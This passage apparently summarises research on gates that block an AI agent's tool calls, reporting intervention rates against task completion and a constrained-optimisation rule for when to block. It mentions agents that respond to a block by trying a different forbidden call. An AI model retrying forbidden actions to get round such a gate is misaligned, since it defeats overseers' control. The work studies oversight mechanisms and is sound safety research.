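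Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Two agents can behave identically without a gate, but after a blocked call, one may stop and the other may try a different forbidden call. Records of an agent running without a gate therefore can't show how well a gate would work. In Ray's tests with a working agent, a strict gate intervened in 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a lighter gate, which intervened in 12% of calls, the agent completed 24.3% of tasks.

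Ray also formulates the gate as a constrained optimisation problem, which minimises the cost of unnecessary blocks while keeping the probability of a violation during the whole task below a limit. The solution blocks a call if

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

where p is the probability that the call is a violation, w is the cost of blocking a harmless call, and λ is the weight that the limit places on violations. Γ is the extra future cost that blocking would cause, for example through further forbidden attempts. With invented values of p = 0.2, w = 1 and λ = 10, the left side is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so the gate blocks the call unless doing so would add more than 1.2 to later costs.

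In a two-step example with a 5% limit on violations, the best gate that remembered the whole history had a cost of 0.55, compared with 1.14 for the best fixed threshold. Calculating such a gate requires a model of how the agent responds to being blocked. Ray specified this model for the example but did not have one for the working agent.
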